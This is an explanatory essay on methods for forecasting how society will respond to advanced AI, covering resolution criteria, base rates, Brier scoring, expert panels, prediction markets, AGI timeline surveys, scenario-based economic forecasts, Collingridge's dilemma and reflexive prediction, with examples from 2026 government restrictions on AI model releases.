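# Methods for forecasting how society will respond to advanced AI

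## What is forecast, and how forecasts are made and scored

Forecasts of how society will respond to advanced AI cover topics such as laws and their enforcement, public opinion, moral attitudes towards AI systems, and the design choices of the companies that build them. Most forecasters in this area use the methods of geopolitical forecasting. They assign a probability to a precisely worded event and later compare it with what happened. Many of the events are years away, so there is still little evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

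A typical question is whether a government will block the release of an AI model by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 50% in a survey of AI experts that closed on June 10, 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Events soon afterward showed that the answer can depend on how the question is worded. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest models of the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The institute did not count this as a blocked release, because the models were already out.

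Then, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House asked OpenAI to limit its coming model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. This came before the release, but it was a request, not an order. When OpenAI announced a wide launch in July, a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the government had given clearance, saying the company didn't need any. Whether a government restricted a release depends partly on how "restricted" is defined, and a forecaster has to settle that before the forecast means anything.

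### Five kinds of response

Society's response to AI can mean stated opinion, moral attitude, enacted law, enforced law or design choice. People often conflate these, but each can change while the other four stay the same.

Stated opinion is what people tell pollsters. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has surveyed Americans since 2021 about sentient AI, meaning systems capable of subjective experience. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for banning its development was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Congress passed no such ban in those years. The figure also depends on who is surveyed. In a second 2024 sample, recruited through the online platform Prolific, support was 57%.

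A moral attitude is a view that something is right or wrong in itself. People treat such convictions as objective facts and resist weighing them against costs and benefits, according to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of the psychology and neuroscience. In the two studies reported in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured principled objection to autonomous weapons with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It deliberately left out objections that depend on results, such as harm to civilians. Suppose a woman opposes these weapons because she expects them to hit the wrong people, and later comes to think machine killing is wrong in itself.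 Her answer to a simple poll question would stay the same, and no law or weapon design would change, but better targeting would no longer win her over.

Enacted law is law in statutes or official regulations, including provisions that have not yet taken effect. For example, the European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the powers in its Article 93 were not due to take effect until August 2026. Some of the institute's forecasters named those powers as the earliest plausible trigger for a blocked release.

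Enforced law is what officials do with their powers, and it can change overnight without a vote. The June directive needed no new statute. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces it to export controls, whose main regulations rest on a 2018 act, and calls their application to AI models unsettled. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, pointed out that the same administration was not enforcing an earlier set of export controls on AI models that it had inherited from President Biden. A forecaster who counted only statutes would have missed both the directive and the lack of enforcement.

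Design choices are developers' decisions about what to build and on what terms to offer it. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and study jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). The company described this as its own policy, and one that hurt it somewhat with customers. Forecasters also ask directly about developers' conduct. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, asks whether some developer will release a leading model that year without an outside check on what harm it could do. By October 2025, 49 people had answered, and their combined estimate was 60%.

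### How the responses influence one another

The usual picture is a loop in which attitudes influence laws and designs, these shape the AI that companies build, and experience of that AI changes attitudes. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) uses the term "world-making" for a broad version of this idea, in which people produce the future through culture, design, engineering, policy and social interaction. There is some evidence for each link in the loop, but each is weaker than the picture suggests.

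In the Sentience Institute's data, people's trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems, along with their perceived risks, predicts whether they favour policies such as slowing AI development or banning data centres. But this relationship is between survey answers, and does not show whether legislators will act on them. The June directive seems to have bypassed the public altogether. By Reddie's account, a researcher at Amazon warned about a jailbreak, and the company's chief executive passed the warning to officials before the directive was issued.

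Inferring what AI will be built from what laws will pass can also go wrong. While Fable was offline, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that keeping a model from the public did nothing to slow development, and noted a report that a more capable version of Mythos had already come out of training. If he is right, forecasting restrictions on release helps us predict who will be able to use a model, but helps much less in predicting how capable the next one will be. A restriction on training would have a different effect.

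Pauketat and colleagues found that Americans who read and watch more about AI tend to express more moral concern for it. This is a correlation, and people who already have that concern may seek out the material. Exposure also doesn't explain much by itself, since the Prolific respondents had more of it than the nationally representative sample but expressed less concern. AI can also prompt governments to act without first changing public attitudes. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability.

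### From a question to a probability

Forecasters begin with resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. Manifold, a website where people bet play money, hosted a question similar to the institute's, *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, and the probability of this happening before 2027 stood at 40%. The rules cover only those two companies and count only legal requirements, so an informal request would not qualify, but restrictions on models already released would. An order like that of June 12, aimed at OpenAI, would therefore resolve Manifold's question as a yes but leave the institute's question open. Manifold's 40% and the institute's 50% are not directly comparable because they are probabilities of different events.

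The rules for resolving a question can almost determine the forecast by themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes a question on whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2027. The institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after a solution is published, so even a proof published in 2026 would come too late, and Mayland put the chance at 2%.

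After defining the event, a forecaster usually looks for a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Choosing the class is the hard part. For a blocked AI release, a class of American AI models offers almost no precedents, since Axios described the GPT-5.6 request as the first of its kind. A class of all products that need a regulator's approval, including medicines, contains many refusals. Neither class is obviously right, and they give very different starting estimates.

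When there are no past cases to draw on, a forecaster can extrapolate from the current level and trend. Mayland had to estimate what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and Mayland assumed it would double every year, which gave forecasts of 2.2% for the end of 2027 and 17.3% for the end of 2030. Mayland then did a pre-mortem, which means imagining that the forecast had turned out wrong and asking why. One possible reason was an accident followed by a regulatory backlash, since even one year without growth would halve the 2030 figure. The median expert forecast for 2027 was higher, at 7.3%. Mayland guessed that the experts had given less weight to regulation and physical obstacles, and so had expected a different social response.

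A probability should also come with a date by which the event would happen. Mowshowitz reported odds of 60% that Fable would return by July 1 and 88% that it would return by July 31. The 88% includes the 60%, so the odds implied a 28% chance that it would return later in July and a 12% chance that it would return after July or not at all.

Many forecasts about AI are conditional: they give the probability of an event on the assumption that some other event happens. An unconditional forecast takes every possible course of other events into account, and a forecaster can build one out of conditional pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious AI accident has a 30% chance of occurring by 2028, that a government would restrict a release with probability 60% after such an accident, and with probability 20% otherwise. The unconditional probability is then

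0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.32, or 32%.

Conditional forecasts do not always show what the condition would cause, though they are easily read that way. The institute's median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Part of that difference may come from other features of a world with rapid progress, such as laxer regulation. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if the assumed event never happens.

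### Scoring

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.

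Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming 90% to look decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.25, because the less frequent misses add so much to it.

A good score requires two qualities, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists as calibration and resolution. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Resolution, which here is unrelated to resolution criteria, means giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that do not. If three of ten bills pass, a forecaster who gave each bill a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21 on average, but has not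 distinguished the bills that pass from those that fail. A forecaster who gave 90% to the three that pass and 10% to the others scores 0.01.

Both qualities can be judged only over many questions. The 50% forecast that governments will block a release will score 0.25 whether or not they do, so it cannot prove the forecasters right or wrong.

### Turning many opinions into one number

An expert panel is a group of specialists who answer the same questions, usually separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 330 members, including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The organisers typically report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 95%, the median is 20%, while the one very high answer raises the mean to 32%. In a Delphi study, a variant of the panel,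 members see anonymous feedback from the group and revise their answers over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys suffer from framing effects, bias in who takes part, and anchoring on the first number people see. Questioning the same people repeatedly helps to separate real changes of mind from noise, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative panel.

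Superforecasters are chosen for their past accuracy, whatever their field. The name comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave it to the most accurate 2% of participants. A company, Good Judgment Inc, now certifies others. Organisers combine superforecasters' answers in the same way as a panel's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares superforecasters with the general public on ForecastBench, a set of questions for testing AI systems against people. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111 and the public's 0.145 (lower is better), even though only about eight superforecasters answered each question, compared with 49 members of the public. Using the mean instead barely changed the superforecasters' score (0.112) but worsened the public's to 0.159. The AI system under test did about as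 well as the superforecasters.

Taking the median of many forecasts limits the effect of outliers but does not correct an error that all the forecasters share. In March 2022, the Sentience Institute invited Metaculus users to predict results from its 2021 survey before they were published. Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, reports that their median forecast of support for a ban on AI sentience was 24.4%, with quartiles at 13% and 38%, while the survey result was 57.7%. That result excludes the 17% of respondents who had no opinion, which the forecasters may not have expected, but support was still about 48% when they are included.

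In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say a dollar, if an event happens. Traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies buy and push the price up, while those who think it is less likely sell and push it down. The price at which trading settles serves as the group's probability. *Wanna bet?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in April 2026, users of Polymarket, the largest such market, put the chance of an American airman being rescued at 15% for one day and 63% for the next. Traders with the most money and confidence move the price most. The article also describes well-timed bets that raised suspicions of inside information. When an official trades on secrets about government action, the price becomes more accurate but the market becomes less fair. Markets also intensify disputes over wording. Moynihan, in *The Only Thing Congress Has Banned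 Is Itself, Kinda*, mentions one in which more than $200 million depended on the definition of a "suit".

### Predicting and recommending

All of these methods estimate what will happen, not what ought to happen. In its statement on the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. This is a recommendation, not an estimate of whether Congress will create such a process. Forecasters' hopes can influence their probabilities, and *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) points out that a published prediction can make its own outcome more likely. But a person can hold both kinds of view without confusing them. Mowshowitz called the suspension of Fable a terrible policy and, in the same article, discussed the odds that it would soon end. The policy being terrible was a reason to expect its end only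 to the extent that the people able to end it agreed.

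## How AI forecasts treat laws and public reaction as inputs

The arrival date of advanced AI depends partly on what governments, companies and the public do before then. A legislature could ban the largest training runs, or investors could stop funding them because customers dislike the results. So anyone who forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks, has to decide how to treat these responses.

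Forecasters handle laws and public reaction in four main ways. They can tell respondents to assume these will have no effect, let each respondent decide how to allow for them, enter them in a model as a delay or a cost, or ask for separate forecasts under stated scenarios. Two forecast dates for AGI can look comparable even though the forecasters handled laws and public reaction differently.

### Assuming the response away

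The best-known example is a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition ended with "Think feasibility, not adoption", and respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

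For narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year. Respondents were to "ignore the question of whether they would choose to". This wording excludes developers' own decisions as well as laws and public opinion.

Each respondent gave three probabilities, each paired with a year, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and 2047 became the headline result.

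A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), dealt with legal limits by changing which tasks counted. Machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, but respondents were to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans". If a country reserves medical diagnosis for licensed doctors, diagnosis no longer counts, so the law cannot delay the date at which machines reach the threshold. If diagnosis was one of the harder tasks, excluding it brings that date forward.

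AI Impacts also asked when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answers have always been decades later than those to the first question. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the results.

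| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions are about what machines could do, so their wording, at least on its face, rules out explaining the gap as the time society would take to adopt machines that can already do the work. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates ought to be close.

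Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have shifted people's expectations. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite being told not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, misreads the question in the same way, describing full automation as requiring "economic deployment".

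Question wording unrelated to society can also shift forecast dates by many years. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group's 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. A difference of a decade or so between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that their respondents expected different laws.

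The respondents are also unrepresentative. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received responses from 1,580 people. It also reports that AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples.

### Leaving it to the forecaster's judgment

Other forecasters ask when something will happen without mentioning laws. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), expert panel members estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a "commercially available AI system" that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times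 the cost of human labour.

The median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert's middle estimate of the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a middle year of 2047.

The year 2050 can mislead because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall chance of 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. The 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century covers every possible reason, including a lasting ban.

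The words "commercially available" make the answer to the institute's question depend on law. If a company built a system that passed every test and a government then banned its sale, the panel should answer that AGI, as defined, does not yet exist. The same ban would not change the answer to Grace and colleagues' question, which was about feasibility. Respondents to the institute's question who expect governments to keep the strongest systems off the market should therefore give a later date. Others who have never thought about the possibility will leave it out, and the median combines both kinds of answer.

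This also makes changes over time harder to interpret. The institute asked the panel twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Panellists may have come to expect more capable AI, faster adoption or weaker regulation, and we cannot tell which from the averages alone. Asking for reasons as well helps, and in the later survey the institute asked panellists what would enable or block AGI by 2040.

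### Entering it as a delay or a cost

Many timeline models project trends in the computing power used to train AI. An influential early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, by drawing comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The forecast date depends on that estimate and on how fast computing gets cheaper, how fast algorithms improve and how much developers will spend on a training run. The model has no separate input for regulation, but a law could still change the result through another input, for example by capping spending.

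In Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), AI that automates part of the economy helps fund or carry out further AI progress. In models with this feedback, a restriction on early systems also delays the progress those systems would have contributed to. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, built its 2025 timelines model around the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. A modeller could represent a restriction in that model as slower growth in task length.

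How the modeller enters the restriction can matter more than how severe it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI needs about 1,000 times the computation of today's largest training run, and that the largest run grows fourfold each year. AGI then arrives in five years, since 4⁵ = 1,024. There are several ways to add a restriction:

- **A tax that doubles the price of computing.** If budgets stay the same, developers get half as much computation each year. But fourfold growth makes up a factor of two in six months, so the delay is half a year.
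- **A one-year freeze on the size of training runs.** The delay is one year, or less if developers save up chips and money and catch up when the freeze ends.
- **A rule that holds growth to twofold a year.** AGI now takes ten years, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the delay is five years.

If a modeller treats regulation as a one-time setback, it will usually have little effect on the forecast because exponential growth soon overwhelms it, but if they treat it as slower growth, it will have a large effect. To choose between these approaches, the modeller needs a view about what governments will do and how developers will react, which they can't infer from trends in computing power.

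There is also little evidence on how strongly progress depends on each input. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much progress would have been lost if only half as much of an input had been available over the previous decade. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or improvements in algorithms would have reduced it the least. But answers varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

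Forecasts of economic growth can also combine regulation with other sources of uncertainty. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments over whether AI could cause "explosive growth", far above historical rates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that they put the odds at roughly 50% by 2100, assuming someone develops AI that can substitute broadly for human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledged regulation as one constraint, alongside physical limits and the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims. The 50% figure does not show how much of the doubt comes from regulation, so a reader who expects stricter laws has no obvious way to adjust it.

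### Forecasting separately under stated scenarios

Karger and colleagues separated the questions in a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

Respondents first read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, it can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described "AI capabilities, not adoption", and that even if such AI systems existed, regulation or social norms could delay their use.

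Respondents then gave each scenario a probability. The economists' averages were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Finally, they forecast economic outcomes, both taking everything into account and assuming each scenario in turn. The economists' median forecasts were as follows.

| Outcome in the US | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
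|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth (five-year average) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Share of work hours assisted by generative AI | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The median economist expected AI to assist with less than a quarter of working time in 2030, even if it outperforms people at most tasks by the end of that year. In their written explanations for modest growth, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. One noted that the median manufacturer had taken 50 years to switch to electricity. AI experts expected more growth by 2050 under rapid progress, at 5.3% a year, but no group's forecast was close to the roughly 30% that Davidson had discussed in 2021.

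In the separate forecasts, Karger and colleagues found more variation among economists considering the same scenario than between scenarios. This counts against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. If he were right, economists should largely agree once they all assume the same capabilities. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely expected growth of 2.6% a year to 2030, against 2.2% for the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group expected slightly lower growth than the second, at 3.3% against 3.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from respondents picturing the same scenario differently.

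Karger and colleagues compare the forecasts for rapid and slow progress and estimate that AI would cause about 10 million of the jobs lost by 2050 under rapid progress. They caution that the two scenarios would probably differ in ways other than AI progress.

The survey also covered six possible government policies. For each, respondents estimated its effect, said whether they supported it, and estimated the chance that the US would adopt it or a similar policy by the end of 2026. When estimating effects, they were to ignore the political conditions under which a government might adopt the policy. The table gives the economists' median estimates for 2030, in percentage points, followed by levels of support.

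| Policy | Effect on GDP growth | Effect on labour force share | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income | 0 | −2.0 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
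| Job guarantee | 0 | +1.0 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Respondents' support for a policy was a poor guide to how likely they thought it was. Most of the public favoured a job guarantee, but the median economist put the chance of one by the end of 2026 at less than 1%. Economists thought the Manhattan Project was the most likely policy, at 15%, although more of them supported retraining and better unemployment insurance.

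None of the six policies would stop a company from training or releasing a model. The electricity tax comes closest, adding $50 per megawatt-hour above a threshold, more than a third of the average US price at the time. The median economist still expected it to have no effect on growth. Some economists thought companies would avoid it cheaply, while others worried data centres would move abroad.

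A more important omission for anyone forecasting society's response is that respondents did not estimate each policy's chance under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They gave only its overall chance by the end of 2026. Many wrote that rapid progress would eventually make new policies more likely, and some thought it would make a universal basic income inevitable. Without estimates for each scenario, forecasters cannot correctly combine the policy forecasts with the scenario forecasts.

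### Combining the pieces

The rule for combining them is the law of total probability, the same calculation as in the earlier example of a serious AI accident. If exactly one of several scenarios s will occur, and P(A | s) is the chance of event A within a scenario, then

P(A) = Σ P(s) × P(A | s)

The same rule works for averages. Economists expected AI to assist with 8.0%, 12.9% and 24.2% of work hours in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Weighting these by the scenario probabilities gives

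0.386 × 8.0 + 0.474 × 12.9 + 0.140 × 24.2 ≈ 12.6%.

Their direct overall forecast was 10.1%. The two figures need not match, because the rule applies to each person's averages and the figures are medians across many people. But a large mismatch in one person's answers is a warning sign. Karger and colleagues asked experts to reconsider such answers, and discarded any overall forecast outside the range of that person's three scenario forecasts.

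Restrictions further complicate forecasts because their probability may depend on how fast AI progresses. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that without restrictions, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by some date under fast progress and 10% under slow progress. A forecaster who ignores restrictions gets an overall chance of 50%.

Now suppose that a restriction would halve the chance of arrival, and that governments would impose one with probability 40% under fast progress but only 5% under slow progress, when there is less to alarm them. The chance of arrival becomes

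- under fast progress: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.72
- under slow progress: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0975
- overall: 0.50 × 0.72 + 0.50 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

A common shortcut is to estimate the overall chance of a restriction and apply it to the overall chance of arrival. This understates the effect of restrictions because they are most likely in the cases where AGI would otherwise have arrived. Here the overall chance of a restriction is 22.5%, the average of 40% and 5%, so the shortcut gives a chance of arrival of 0.50 × (1 − 0.225 × 0.5), or about 44%.

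The same numbers show how a conditional forecast can hide an effect. AGI arrives in 40.6% of the cases with a restriction and 41.0% of the cases without one. Comparing only these two figures would suggest that restrictions do almost nothing, even though each one halves the chance of arrival. Restrictions tend to occur when progress is fast, and fast progress almost cancels out their effect in the comparison. A forecaster estimating a restriction's effect has to ask about it separately for each speed of progress.

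### Why published timelines can disagree

Two forecasters could agree on every number in that example and still publish different results. One might report 50%, the chance of arrival without restrictions, and the other 41%, the chance with everything taken into account. A reader who saw only the two percentages might think the forecasters disagreed about the technology.

Real timelines are harder to reconcile because they differ in several ways at once. The AI Impacts survey of 2024 put a 50% chance of machines doing every task at 2042, while the institute's expert panel gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's date was later even though its standard was easier to meet in two respects, since it covered only non-physical work and allowed the AI to cost five times as much as a person. The panellists may have expected governments or companies to keep systems off the market.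 But the two groups also contained different people and answered at different times, and the way the questions asked for dates could explain the eight-year gap by itself.

Agreeing on the assumptions would not settle every disagreement. The RAND report notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about timelines. A forecaster can at least show the source of a disagreement by publishing two numbers, one assuming no new restrictions and one taking everything into account.

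### Whether to assume responses away

The main argument for assuming away legal and public responses is that it lets forecasters answer a clear question about something they understand. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI development. A machine-learning researcher's guess about what the US Congress will do could add more noise than information. It seems better to ask researchers what is feasible and people who study politics what governments will permit.

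Separate answers are also easier to update. When a government unexpectedly restricts a model, a forecaster can revise the chance of further restrictions without changing the estimate of what is technically possible. But this requires researchers to provide more than a single date. As the example with fast and slow progress shows, the forecaster needs the probability of arrival and the probability of a restriction at each speed of progress.

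People who repeat the survey's results tend to leave out this assumption. Karger and colleagues carefully drew the same distinction in their own survey, yet they summarise the 2023 results as a median estimate that AI will outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, without mentioning feasibility or the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Portfolio likewise presents 2042 as the year researchers expect such machines to appear. Selective quotation adds to the problem. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that reports have quoted the dates for tasks far more often than the much later dates for occupations, and proposes combining both sets of answers into one estimate. That would make selective quotation harder, but it would not tell readers what respondents had assumed about laws.

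The assumption is also unclear, because Grace and colleagues did not define "major negative disruption" in the question. A world war presumably counts, but respondents had to decide for themselves whether a licensing law or a two-year pause in training did too. Recent trends in AI also reflect how governments and customers have behaved so far, so someone who extends those trends is assuming that society's response will stay as permissive as it has been, rather than leaving it out of the forecast.

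It may be impossible to separate feasibility from adoption completely. Companies pay for training runs partly from sales and partly with money from investors who expect more sales. A law that kept AI out of hospitals and banks would reduce both sources of money, and so could delay when the next system becomes feasible. Even a respondent who follows the instructions exactly may therefore have to account for such laws.

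## Why social responses are hard to forecast

### Collingridge's dilemma

A forecaster who tries to estimate laws and public reaction, instead of assuming there will be none, first faces a problem of timing. *The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) describes this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody can yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910 a city could easily have limited cars, but few people foresaw suburbs that residents can leave only by car. Cities with such suburbs now understand the problem but can't easily undo it.

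The Collingridge dilemma, which concerns the control of technology, also makes society's response harder to predict. Early on, a forecaster has to guess what harm AI will do and how people will react to harm they have not yet experienced. Any mistake about the harm carries over into the forecast of the reaction. Later, the harm is visible, but the reaction also depends on what people would lose by giving up the technology, so a forecaster who looks only at the harm will expect too strong a response.

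The dilemma is less severe partly because people often respond to effects they only expect. Most Americans in the Sentience Institute's surveys supported banning sentient AI, though nobody had shown that any existed. US officials issued the June 2026 directive after a warning about a jailbreak. Dependence on a technology can also help forecasters, because it makes drastic change less likely. Once hospitals and banks depend on AI, a total ban is improbable, so forecasters can concentrate on milder rules.

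Some AI systems are also much easier to withdraw than others. Anthropic was able to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, but a developer that lets people download a model can't take back the copies. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after adopting them. Forecasters can also consider whether a system can be corrected, since a government that reacts late to a downloadable model has fewer options.

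### Forecasts that change what they predict

A reflexive forecast is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to the problem in a 1948 essay on self-fulfilling prophecies. In his best-known example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when a warning leads people to prevent the event.

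Suppose that a government will ban a type of AI system with probability 0.6 if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of p worries developers, who add safeguards that lower the probability to 0.6 − 0.4p. If a forecaster announces 0.6, the probability falls to 0.36 and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces 0.36 instead, developers worry less and the probability is 0.456, so that forecast is wrong too. *Reflexive Prediction* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1965) reports that this apparently endless series of corrections originally led people to believe that correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible.

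The forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a forecast that will still be right after people react to it. Here that means solving p = 0.6 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. If the forecaster announces 43%, developers' reactions bring the chance of a ban to about 43%.

Two papers from 1954 showed that such a number exists under broad conditions. The social scientist Herbert Simon considered how polls affect elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered how price forecasts affect markets. For a single probability, the condition is as follows. Let R(p) be the true probability once a forecaster has announced p. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, then at least one p between 0 and 1 satisfies

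R(p) = p

This is because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If the difference changes without jumping as p goes from 0 to 1, it must equal zero for some p, so R(p) = p there. The general theorem also requires the variables to be bounded, as probabilities always are.

If the true probability jumps as the announced forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast to announce. Suppose developers do nothing until the forecast reaches 0.5, and then all add safeguards that cut the chance of a ban from 0.6 to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low, because the true probability is then 0.6, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, because the true probability is then 0.1. A jump does not always cause this problem. If developers acted only once the forecast reached 0.7, a forecast of 0.6 would be correct.

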